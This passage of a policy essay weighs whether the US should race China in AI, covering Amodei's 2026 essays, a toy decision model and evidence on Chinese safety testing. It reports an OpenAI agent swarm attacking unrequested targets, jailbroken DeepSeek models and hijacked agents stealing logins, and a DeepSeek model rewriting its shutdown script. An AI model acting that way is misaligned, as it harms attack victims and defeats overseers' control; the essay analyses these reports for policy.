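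Amodei has changed his view on speed a good deal since 2024, though his views on China have changed very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for wanting American companies to slow down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

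Both reasons concern own-system risk, the catastrophic risk from American frontier systems themselves. Amodei changed his mind about premise 6 but not about the premises on China, and that was enough to turn him against going as fast as possible. He still holds the other two conclusions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and wants Washington to maintain export controls. When Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took Trump's side against him, they disagreed about how fast America should go, not whether it should stay ahead.

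### The test of dependence

An argument can mention a belief often without depending on it. We can test whether it does by assuming the belief is false, removing everything that rests on it, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. For example, a couple might decide against a house because the roof leaks and because it costs twice what they can borrow. If the roof were fixed, they still couldn't buy the house, so their decision didn't depend on the leak.

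Beijing's indifference is not one of the seven premises, so the test has two stages. The first is to suppose that Beijing is not indifferent, in one or more of the four senses (belief, priority, practice and response to offers), and ask which premises fail. The second is to ask whether the three conclusions still follow from the remaining premises.

Passing the test does not make an argument sound, because its remaining premises may be false. The test also does not measure an argument's strength. If a conclusion loses one of two good reasons, the remaining reason may still support it, but too weakly to outweigh a serious risk on the other side.

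### The China passage in "We Must Pace the Frontier"

A short passage in Amodei's September essay suits this test well. Stefan Bauschard (2026) quotes it in full and criticises it at length in *The Race to What?*. In the passage, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and gives two reasons. The first is that projects associated with the Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment risks are the dangers from systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. The second is that "even if they avoid those risks", those projects could dominate democracies by military force, for example with AI-driven drones.

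The first reason is the carelessness premise, and the second is a military version of the authoritarian-control premise. Amodei's claim loses its support only if both fail. If Chinese companies are just as careful as American ones, the first reason fails, but the second is unaffected because Amodei wrote it for exactly that case. If the Party would never use AI to coerce anyone, the second reason fails, and the argument that a Chinese lead is dangerous rests entirely on evidence about how Chinese companies build and test their models.

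The first reason concerns practice, the third of the four senses of indifference. It is a claim about what Chinese projects will do, so Xi's beliefs matter only to the extent that they change what those projects do. It is also a comparison, so it can fail because of American conduct as well as Chinese conduct. American companies may be working hard to prevent alignment risks, but they are also taking them. Amodei's own essay reports that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

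The second reason needs a strong form of premise 1, which Bauschard questions. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country could have the best general model while another had better robots, more factories or stronger cyber defences. A higher score does not supply the minerals, components, energy and trained crews that drones need. He would accept that a Chinese lead was dangerous if it meant, say, cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor survive, but he thinks Amodei asserts this kind of gap without showing how it would arise.

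The objection works well against the idea that any Chinese lead would bring domination. It is weaker against the idea that a large lead would, and Chhabra's testimony gives some reason to worry about China in particular. He puts China's manufacturing and defence industrial base at more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's. With that capacity, China might turn a modest advantage in AI into weapons faster than the United States could. By the same reasoning, though, an American lead in models may matter less than advocates of racing suppose.

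Bauschard also sees a contradiction in the essay, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI will remain an obedient tool of the state. This is unfair to the passage, which covers Chinese systems that escape control under its first danger and those that obey under its second. The criticism works better against the hope people place in an American lead. American systems might also escape control, and then Americans would not be in charge even if America were ahead.

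The passage would therefore support denying China chips and refusing to stop AI development unilaterally, even if Beijing were as worried about catastrophe as Amodei is. It does not support going as fast as possible. Amodei uses it to argue that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead allows.

### Which premises need indifference

The same test, applied to all seven premises, gives this result:

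| Premise | Suppose Beijing were not indifferent | Does the premise need indifference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI gives the leader great power | The power would be the same | No |
| 2. China can and will build it | Fear need not stop a country from building | No |
| 3a. A Chinese-led project would be more dangerous | Careful Chinese developers would remove the difference | Yes, in practice |
| 3b. The Party would misuse even safe AI | Safe AI can still serve repression or conquest | No |
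| 4. China would not slow in return | Distrust or rivalry could still prevent it | No, but indifference makes it likelier |
| 5. Racing makes an American lead much likelier | The effect depends mainly on chips, security and American speed | No |
| 6. Racing adds less risk than it gains | The added risk comes mainly from American systems | No |

The American companies are the best evidence that premise 2 can be true even if Beijing takes AI risk seriously. Amodei has warned about catastrophe for years and has kept building AI, partly because he thinks others would build it anyway. Chinese leaders could reason the same way. Fear would make premise 2 false only if it led Beijing to give up advanced AI altogether, which no Chinese official has suggested.

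Premise 3a does not depend on why a project neglects safety. A project that skips safety tests is more dangerous than one that runs them, whether it skips them because of disbelief in AI risk, government pressure or a shortage of chips.

Premise 4 follows from Beijing's indifference only if indifference means that Beijing would refuse restraint whatever Washington offered. In that case, it would also refuse to slow down in return for an American slowdown. But premise 4 could be true without such indifference, because Beijing might refuse that offer and accept a better one. If indifference instead means disbelieving the danger or giving safety a low priority, it makes refusal more likely but not certain.

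Amodei's explanation of premise 4 doesn't assume that Beijing is indifferent to AI risk. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he said that if the two countries were neck and neck, AI's economic and military value would make it rational for both to keep pushing, "absent very strong evidence of danger". Both governments might stop if the danger became plain enough, so Beijing's beliefs about the risk still affect how likely premise 4 is to be true.

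Distrust can also lead Beijing to refuse a slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, responded to the September debate by quoting experts who said that American officials and company heads both wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. A state newspaper has its own reasons to print this, and one analyst does not speak for Beijing. Still, a Chinese leader who feared catastrophe could decline to join Amodei's plan, which pairs an American slowdown with tighter export controls.

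Premise 5 can fail even if everything Americans say about Beijing is true. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is computing power rather than a research lead of a few months. He puts that advantage at about nine to one; Rhodium Group's figure is nearer six to one, which is still large. Parrack adds that hurrying may not save time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. And if China can steal the weights of American models, it can take much of the lead overnight, however quickly the Americans built it.

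He may overestimate how easily computing power turns into a lead, given how close Chinese models already are. But if he is even partly right, export controls and better security contribute more to the lead than speed does. That would strengthen the case for denying China chips and weaken the case for going as fast as possible.

Premise 6 compares the risk that racing adds with what racing gains. If the carelessness premise is true, part of the gain is avoiding the extra danger of a Chinese-led project. Indifference therefore affects the comparison only through premise 3a, and including it again under premise 6 would count it twice. The added risk comes mostly from American systems built too quickly, though China's reaction may add more. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to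 artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Beijing would be more likely to do this if it took AI very seriously than if it dismissed it.

If Beijing is not indifferent to AI risk in any sense, premise 3a fails and premise 4 becomes less certain. Premise 3b can still support the case against America stopping alone, as long as China would keep going if America stopped. The case for denying China chips is easier to defend, because it never relied on premise 4. The case for going as fast as possible is the most vulnerable of the three, because racing loses part of its expected benefit while all the danger from American systems remains.

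## A worked calculation of which beliefs decide the question

Whether racing gains more than it risks depends on beliefs about how dangerous a Chinese-led project would be, how bad a Chinese lead would be even if the AI were safe, and whether China would slow down in return. A small model can show how these beliefs combine and which could change the answer. Its numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates.

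### The model

The United States either races or slows to a careful pace. Then either the United States or China leads when AI becomes powerful enough to matter, and the leader's project turns out safe or ends in catastrophe. An American-led safe outcome is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0 whoever causes it. The other quantities are:

- v: the worth of a Chinese-led safe outcome
- qR and qS: the chance that the United States leads if it races (qR) or slows (qS)
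- rR and rS: the chance of catastrophe under an American lead if the United States races (rR) or slows (rS)
- rC: the chance of catastrophe under a Chinese lead

Someone whose v is 0.5 would be equally content with a Chinese-led safe outcome and with a coin toss between catastrophe and an American-led safe outcome. The closer v is to 1, the less a person cares which country leads.

A Chinese lead turns out safe with probability 1 − rC, so its expected worth, w, is (1 − rC)v. The expected worth of each policy is then:

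Racing: qR(1 − rR) + (1 − qR)w

Slowing: qS(1 − rS) + (1 − qS)w

Racing is better if the first sum is larger than the second. Moving the terms that contain w to one side gives:

qR(1 − rR) − qS(1 − rS) > (qR − qS)w

The left side is how much racing increases the chance of a safe, American-led outcome. The right side is the value lost because racing makes a Chinese lead less likely, since a Chinese lead usually has some value too.

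Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of leading if it races and 60% if it slows (qR = 0.9, qS = 0.6). Suppose also that racing raises the risk posed by American systems from 10% to 30% (rS = 0.1, rR = 0.3). Racing then gives a 63% chance of an American-led safe outcome and slowing gives 54%. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.3w, so racing is better only if w is below 0.3.

### Three views of China

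Whether w falls below 0.3 depends on what one believes about China:

| View of China | rC | v | w | Worth of racing | Worth of slowing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As careful as a racing America, tolerable in charge | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.665 | 0.680 | Slow |
| Careless, tolerable in charge | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.650 | 0.620 | Race |
| Careful, very bad in charge | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.648 | 0.612 | Race |

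The last two views have almost nothing in common, yet both favour racing. Carelessness and authoritarian misuse can substitute for each other because they affect the decision only through w. An American who moved from the second view to the third would drop the carelessness premise entirely and still want to race.

How much Chinese carelessness matters depends on v. If v is below 0.3, racing is better even if a Chinese-led project carries no catastrophic risk. If v is 0.5, racing is better only if rC is above 0.4. If v is 1, meaning a safe Chinese-led outcome is as good as a safe American-led one, racing is better only if rC is above 0.7. Evidence about how Chinese companies build and test their models should therefore matter most to people who would find a Chinese lead acceptable.

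In the third view, slowing cuts the overall chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, from 28% to 10%, but raises the chance of a safe Chinese lead by 27 points, from 9% to 36%. Racing still comes out ahead because a v of 0.2 makes a safe Chinese lead four-fifths as bad as catastrophe, and four-fifths of 27 is 21.6, which is more than 18.

People disagree about v for moral as well as factual reasons. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* takes a fairly utilitarian view, valuing democracy and human rights only for their effect on welfare. It treats some common objections to the Party as less decisive in the long term than they seem. Someone who values political freedom for its own sake will choose a lower v even if they agree with the paper about what the Party would do.

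Experience can also change people's minds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act out an AI race. The researchers who ran it live in Britain and the United States and are strongly committed to Western values, but they came to see a Chinese win as far better than a global catastrophe. Their view implies a high v, provided Western states keep their autonomy.

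### Danger from American systems

Where racing comes out better in the table, a small increase in rR would reverse the result. Racing stops being better once rR rises above one third in the second view and above 0.34 in the third. Nobody can estimate the risk from American systems precisely enough to tell 30% from 34%.

If rR reaches 0.4, racing and slowing each give a 54% chance of an American-led safe outcome. Racing is then no better than slowing for any w of zero or more, so even someone who thought a Chinese lead as bad as extinction would gain nothing by racing. At that point, an argument about China's faults can justify racing only if it shows that a Chinese lead would be worse than extinction.

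The result depends on how much risk racing adds, not on how dangerous AI is overall. If American systems carried a 40% risk at either speed, the left side of the inequality would be 0.18 and racing would be better whenever w was below 0.6. A pessimist therefore has more reason to race the less they think a careful pace improves safety.

### If China slows down too

So far, the chance of an American lead has fallen to 60% when the United States slows, because China keeps going. Suppose instead that China slows too, so that qS is 0.85. Slowing then gives a 76.5% chance of an American-led safe outcome, against 63% for racing. Slowing is better for every w of zero or more, including the w in all three views of China.

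Whether China would also slow down can therefore matter more than how careful it is. If v is 0.2, a Chinese slowdown would make slowing the better choice, but no improvement in Chinese safety practice could, because even a Chinese project with no catastrophic risk would leave w at 0.2.

Slowing down can be the better choice even if China probably won't reciprocate. In the third view, racing and slowing are equally good if there is a 20% chance that China will follow an American slowdown. If a Chinese lead is worth nothing, that break-even chance rises to 40%. On these numbers, only the claim that China will never slow down clearly supports racing, and that is a much stronger claim than that it probably won't.

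This picture of reciprocity is generous, because it assumes China slows enough to preserve most of the American lead and doesn't cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has a simple model of when a state would break an AI agreement. It values continued cooperation at 1 and a catastrophe at 0, and assigns the catastrophe a probability. A state that breaks the agreement has about a 50% chance of winning the resulting race if its rival notices quickly, and a much better chance if the rival notices late.

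Suppose a state values winning at 2 and losing at 0. With a 50% chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth at most 1, and less if there is any risk of catastrophe. If slow detection raises the chance of winning to 90%, breaking it is worthwhile unless the risk of catastrophe is above 44%. Reciprocity thus depends on both goodwill and how well each side can monitor the other.

### Reactions, repeated choices and war

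The model has two players and one choice, and each probability stays fixed whatever the other side does. These simplifications do not all favour the same policy.

China could respond to an American race by speeding up. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes the general point that a bet that looks profitable in isolation can lose value once rivals react. If this cut qR from 0.9 to 0.75, racing would give only a 52.5% chance of an American-led safe outcome, and slowing would be better for every w of zero or more.

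Pressure from the race could also make China less careful. On the second view, v is 0.5 and rC is 0.6. If rC fell to 0.3 when the United States slowed down, slowing would be worth 0.68 and racing 0.65, so slowing would become the better choice. In that case, Chinese carelessness would be partly a result of the race and therefore a poor reason to race.

Governments can also change course, so the United States could slow down, watch what China did and speed up again if China kept going. This makes slowing more attractive than it would be as a single irreversible choice, as long as the United States loses little of its lead while waiting. Adding more players probably makes slowing less attractive, since each government would have to worry about several rivals, and American companies would still be competing with one another.

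War is the most serious omission. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race could make war more likely by shortening the time for decisions in a crisis, obscuring the balance of power and raising fears that it is about to shift. They doubt that either country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival, but think one might take that risk if it saw the other's AI improving itself rapidly.

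Suppose a war is as bad as any other catastrophe. In the third view, racing then loses its advantage if it adds even a 6% chance of war. But slowing may also risk war. In the Intelligence Rising games, strong safety efforts often failed near the end because states that were behind started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its dominance. Only the difference between the two risks counts for or against racing.

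Rendall and colleagues also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. The model leaves out this risk by fixing the value of an American-led safe outcome at 1. If the risk lowered that value to 0.8, racing would be better only if w were below 0.24.

### If permanent tyranny is worse than extinction

Some people would give a Chinese-led safe outcome a value below zero, because extinction would end suffering along with everything good, while a permanent tyranny could inflict suffering indefinitely. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction and possibly worse.

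Cold War officials reasoned similarly when they said "better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the same attitude could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

If v is negative, Chinese carelessness raises w instead of lowering it. Let v be −1, so that a Chinese-led safe outcome is as far below extinction as an American-led one is above it. Then w is −0.9 if China is careful (rC = 0.1) and −0.4 if it is careless (rC = 0.6). The careless case is better because a catastrophe would at least prevent the tyranny. Carelessness and authoritarian misuse are therefore no longer interchangeable in the model. Someone with these values should fear a careful Chinese project more than a reckless one, and would contradict themselves by citing Chinese recklessness as a further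 reason to race.

They would also tolerate far more danger from American systems. With w at −0.9, racing remains better until rR reaches 0.7, compared with 0.34 in the third view. But if China slows too and qS is 0.85, slowing is better, at 0.63 against 0.54 for racing, because it then gives up very little of the American lead and makes American systems much safer. Racing would be better only if w were below −2.7.

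Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction can still give v a positive value, because v is an average over everything a safe Chinese lead might bring. Suppose such a lead had a 10% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, worth −1, and otherwise produced a world worth 0.6. Then v would be 0.44, and if China were careful, slowing would be better than racing. Racing would become better if the chance of permanent tyranny were above one in six.

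So a great deal depends on the word "permanent". The economist Bryan Caplan, whose work the profile discusses, puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism at 5% over the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower because it expects most long-lasting tyrannies to end eventually. The chance that a Chinese lead would produce perpetual totalitarianism is a separate figure and could be higher. Caplan notes that past totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or when a leader died and the successor relaxed control. Better surveillance, longer lives for leaders or the absence of free countries could stop future regimes from ending in these ways.

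The philosopher Toby Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it locks off almost all of humanity's potential, even if it eventually ends. He calls one that leaves humanity's prospects intact afterwards "a dark age in our story".

During the Cold War, the philosopher Jeff McMahan made the opposing argument in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), that nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet domination. He thought most people would find life under the Soviets worth living, and those who did not could still choose death, whereas a war would take that choice away from everyone else. Above all, he thought it mattered more that future generations exist than that they live free of Soviet rule. He concluded that giving up nuclear weapons would be better than the existing policy of deterrence, as long as it didn't raise the chance of Soviet domination by significantly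 more than it lowered the chance of war.

McMahan's argument supports a high v if Chinese dominance would resemble Soviet rule. It is weaker if the regime could use AI to make itself permanent, because future generations would then have no prospect of freedom. His proviso about probabilities is still useful, since it concerns the same tradeoff as the model, which is how much more risk of domination people would accept for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

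### Published models of the race

Several researchers have built more elaborate models, and their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from and what the rival will do.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the model closest to the one above and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe is C, which can be greater than 1. Pausing carries no risk of catastrophe, and racing carries a 15% risk, based on surveys of AI researchers.

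In their case of two equally capable states, the contest is winner-takes-all and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Under their formula, racing makes sense unless C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and pausing makes sense only if C is above about 8.9.

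On a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a safe win is 1, these thresholds are v = 0.61 and v = 0.90. A state that puts v between them should pause if it expects its rival to pause and race if it expects its rival to race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. In it, two governments with the same fears and values could end up either racing or pausing, depending only on what each expects of the other.

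They also find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. They argue that fear of losing control is growing and may soon make a moratorium rational. But much of their evidence is American polling and Western policy from 2023 and 2024, and we can infer little from it about how Beijing weighs the same danger.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. When a catastrophe would hit both sides equally, the harm appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. A larger catastrophe therefore deters neither player and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy despite expecting a negative payoff.

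The simple model gives a similar result if rR, rS and rC are all the same. The risks then drop out of the inequality, and racing is better whenever v is below 1, whether the common risk is 1% or 90%. This holds only if a country's own speed has no effect on the danger. If racing makes American systems riskier than a careful pace would, the extra risk doesn't cancel. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that the rival is already accelerating. One of Tan's remedies, an agreement to share the winner's gains, would weaken the first assumption by making second place worth more.

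*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), takes a position between these two. The first country to build artificial general intelligence receives A and the other receives B, and both pay a cost c if either has accelerated. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of finishing first. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If x is 0.2, for example, c must be less than 30% of the difference between A and B.

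If c is larger than that, two cautious countries have no reason to defect. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate too, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Slowing down alone therefore doesn't make a country any safer in that model. In the invented example it makes the United States considerably safer, because a slower United States still leads 60% of the time, with systems that are much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the answer could change if two accelerating countries create more danger than one. They conclude that shared fear of catastrophe makes mutual restraint possible, but that each side also needs a way to verify that the other is holding back.

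## Would a Chinese-led project be more dangerous?

The premise that a Chinese-led project would be more careless is the only part of the case for racing that fails outright if Beijing is not indifferent to AI risk. It is also hard to test, because no Chinese company leads the world in AI yet. Anyone defending the premise has to guess how Chinese developers would behave in the lead, based on how they behave now, when they are a few months behind.

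Much of the evidence people cite comes from *2028*, a paper Anthropic published in May 2026. Anthropic accepts that a growing number of researchers in China's AI companies and policy circles worry about safety, but argues that this has not led to safety practices as strong as American ones. It points to how few safety tests Chinese companies publish, how readily two Chinese models helped with harmful requests, and how often Chinese companies release the weights of models that people could misuse.

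### What Chinese companies publish

By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. None had disclosed tests of whether its models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A newer count also found little published safety testing. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

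That percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The nine companies had 857 releases, about 95 each, and few of those can have been frontier models. Companies may also test in private. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without disclosing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

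Private testing is still worse than public testing, because outsiders can't check it and other companies can't learn from it. But a count of publications measures openness about safety work, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the models are. SemiAnalysis also counted only Chinese companies, and the claim that a Chinese-led project would be more dangerous requires a comparison with companies elsewhere.

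### Tests of whether models refuse

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST released the results on 30 September 2025 as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In tests that used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

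CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

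CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out, so the results leave out any filters on the company's own service. The test is therefore a better guide to what a criminal could do with the weights than to how carefully DeepSeek treats its own users. The setting was not politically neutral either, since the Commerce Secretary used the findings to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Even so, the gap between DeepSeek's models and their US rivals is too large to blame on the test's design alone.

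Anthropic's other example is an independent April 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Anthropic, Kimi failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did.

Results from later tests are more mixed. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI gave GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model, 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it.

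But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without an openly malicious purpose, the model refused none of them. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI again tested the Chinese models using downloaded weights, while the American models had their companies' extra filters on.

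NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 was also less capable than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. In *Security Stress Test*, a study from the research group FAR.AI, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but even low-skilled attackers could easily get round its safeguards.

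The best Chinese models have therefore become better at refusing openly malicious requests, but they remain easier to misuse than American ones, especially when a request looks like ordinary technical work.

### Misuse and loss of control

A refusal test measures whether a model will help a person do harm. Loss of control can happen even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A model could refuse every question about nerve gas and still work against its makers, or answer them all without having dangerous aims of its own.

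Amodei claimed in his September essay that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were preventing. Nearly all the test results in his company's paper concern misuse. A company that does little to make its models refuse harmful requests may well neglect alignment too, but that is an inference about its habits, and the two kinds of work need different methods.

Direct evidence on loss of control is scarce. In late November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a test in which a DeepSeek model could interfere with its own shutdown. The model tried to rewrite the shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This worrying result suggests that open weights matter for loss of control as well as misuse,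 since people who download the model don't get those guardrails. But American models would have to take the same test to show whether the DeepSeek model was unusually bad.

Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. One reason may be that Chinese testers focus on other concerns. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority, though it wanted long-term monitoring. The newsletter also reported CAICT's observation that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious users, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

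That may be changing. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT added frontier risks to its main safety benchmark in February 2026. CAICT has also been willing to criticise Chinese products. In July 2025 it published safety evaluations of 15 models from three Chinese companies, and its tests have found high risks in Chinese models. But most of its results are anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes, so customers can't use them to avoid the worst models.

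### Promises and policies

Chinese companies have made many safety promises, though signing a general commitment takes little effort. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. That same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia, a social enterprise, published a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't bind the companies that build the leading models.

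DeepSeek's risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, is much more specific. It covers cyberattack, chemical and biological harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, which includes self-replication and self-improvement. DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers for each danger:

- L1: The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release its weights under standard procedures.
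- L2: The model at least matches the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse it against red lines, reduce the risks, test it without guardrails and get approval from an ethics committee.
- L3: The model at least matches the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release its weights only with committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines.

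These tiers measure danger relative to what other companies have already released. If a rival publishes a model that can help build a biological weapon, DeepSeek's next model could fall into L1 even if it were only slightly less capable. The policy could therefore become looser as the field becomes more dangerous. It would be strictest if DeepSeek led the world, because all its best models would be in L3.

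The policy also has gaps in enforcement. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing its full analyses. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, the ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. Liu adds that it is unclear whether companies will strictly enforce such promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The approval rules also concern release, but a system might escape control inside the company before anyone had decided whether to release it.

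When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). A company that didn't care about misuse would have little reason to make its product worse at a skill customers pay for. But the government had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier, so Moonshot may have been trying to stay out of trouble.

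ByteDance's reported new top-level department for AI data and safety is harder to judge, because most of the work that TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes is finding, cleaning and generating training data. Chinese safety research has a longer record. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2024, though it found less work on interpreting what happens inside large models. Publishing this research doesn't guarantee that companies use it in their products.

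American promises are not especially firm either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published fuller frameworks, but these still had "weak teeth".

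American companies have a stronger record of accepting delays. Liu mentions that OpenAI paused some of its internal training this year to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic has put off training its next model from November to January. These delays are probably the best evidence for the carelessness premise about loss of control, because they slowed the companies down and involved work inside the laboratory. But a company that is ahead can stop for two months and stay ahead, and no Chinese company has yet been in that position.

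### What the law requires

Beijing can make AI companies change their products quickly. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba and then ByteDance took AI agent features offline until they could comply with new rules on human-like AI services, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). The rules also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Few Western governments could get their largest technology companies to respond so quickly.

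So far, Beijing has mostly used this power for other purposes. The article on AI that it added to the Cybersecurity Law creates no new binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China. China does require safety testing, but Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* explains that much of it checks whether models meet the Party's definition of safety. A model can pass by avoiding forbidden political subjects and still be easy to turn into a hacking tool.

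The Chinese government has the power to demand better tests for catastrophic risk and has not done so. This is the best evidence that indifference, in the sense of giving the risk low priority, contributes to weak safety practice. But the government could also be working slowly on an unfamiliar problem, as most governments are.

Beijing's attitude to open weights is changing. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials considered none of them an unacceptable risk. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, or even barring their public release. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thought it unclear whether such proposals came from concern about alignment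 or from fear that Chinese technology would leak.

### Why practice might be weak without indifference

A shortage of chips could explain part of the gap. According to an article in Lawfare, almost every AI researcher its writers met in China complained of too little computing power. When chips are scarce, safety tests and the filters that detect abuse on a closed service compete for them with serving customers and training the next model.

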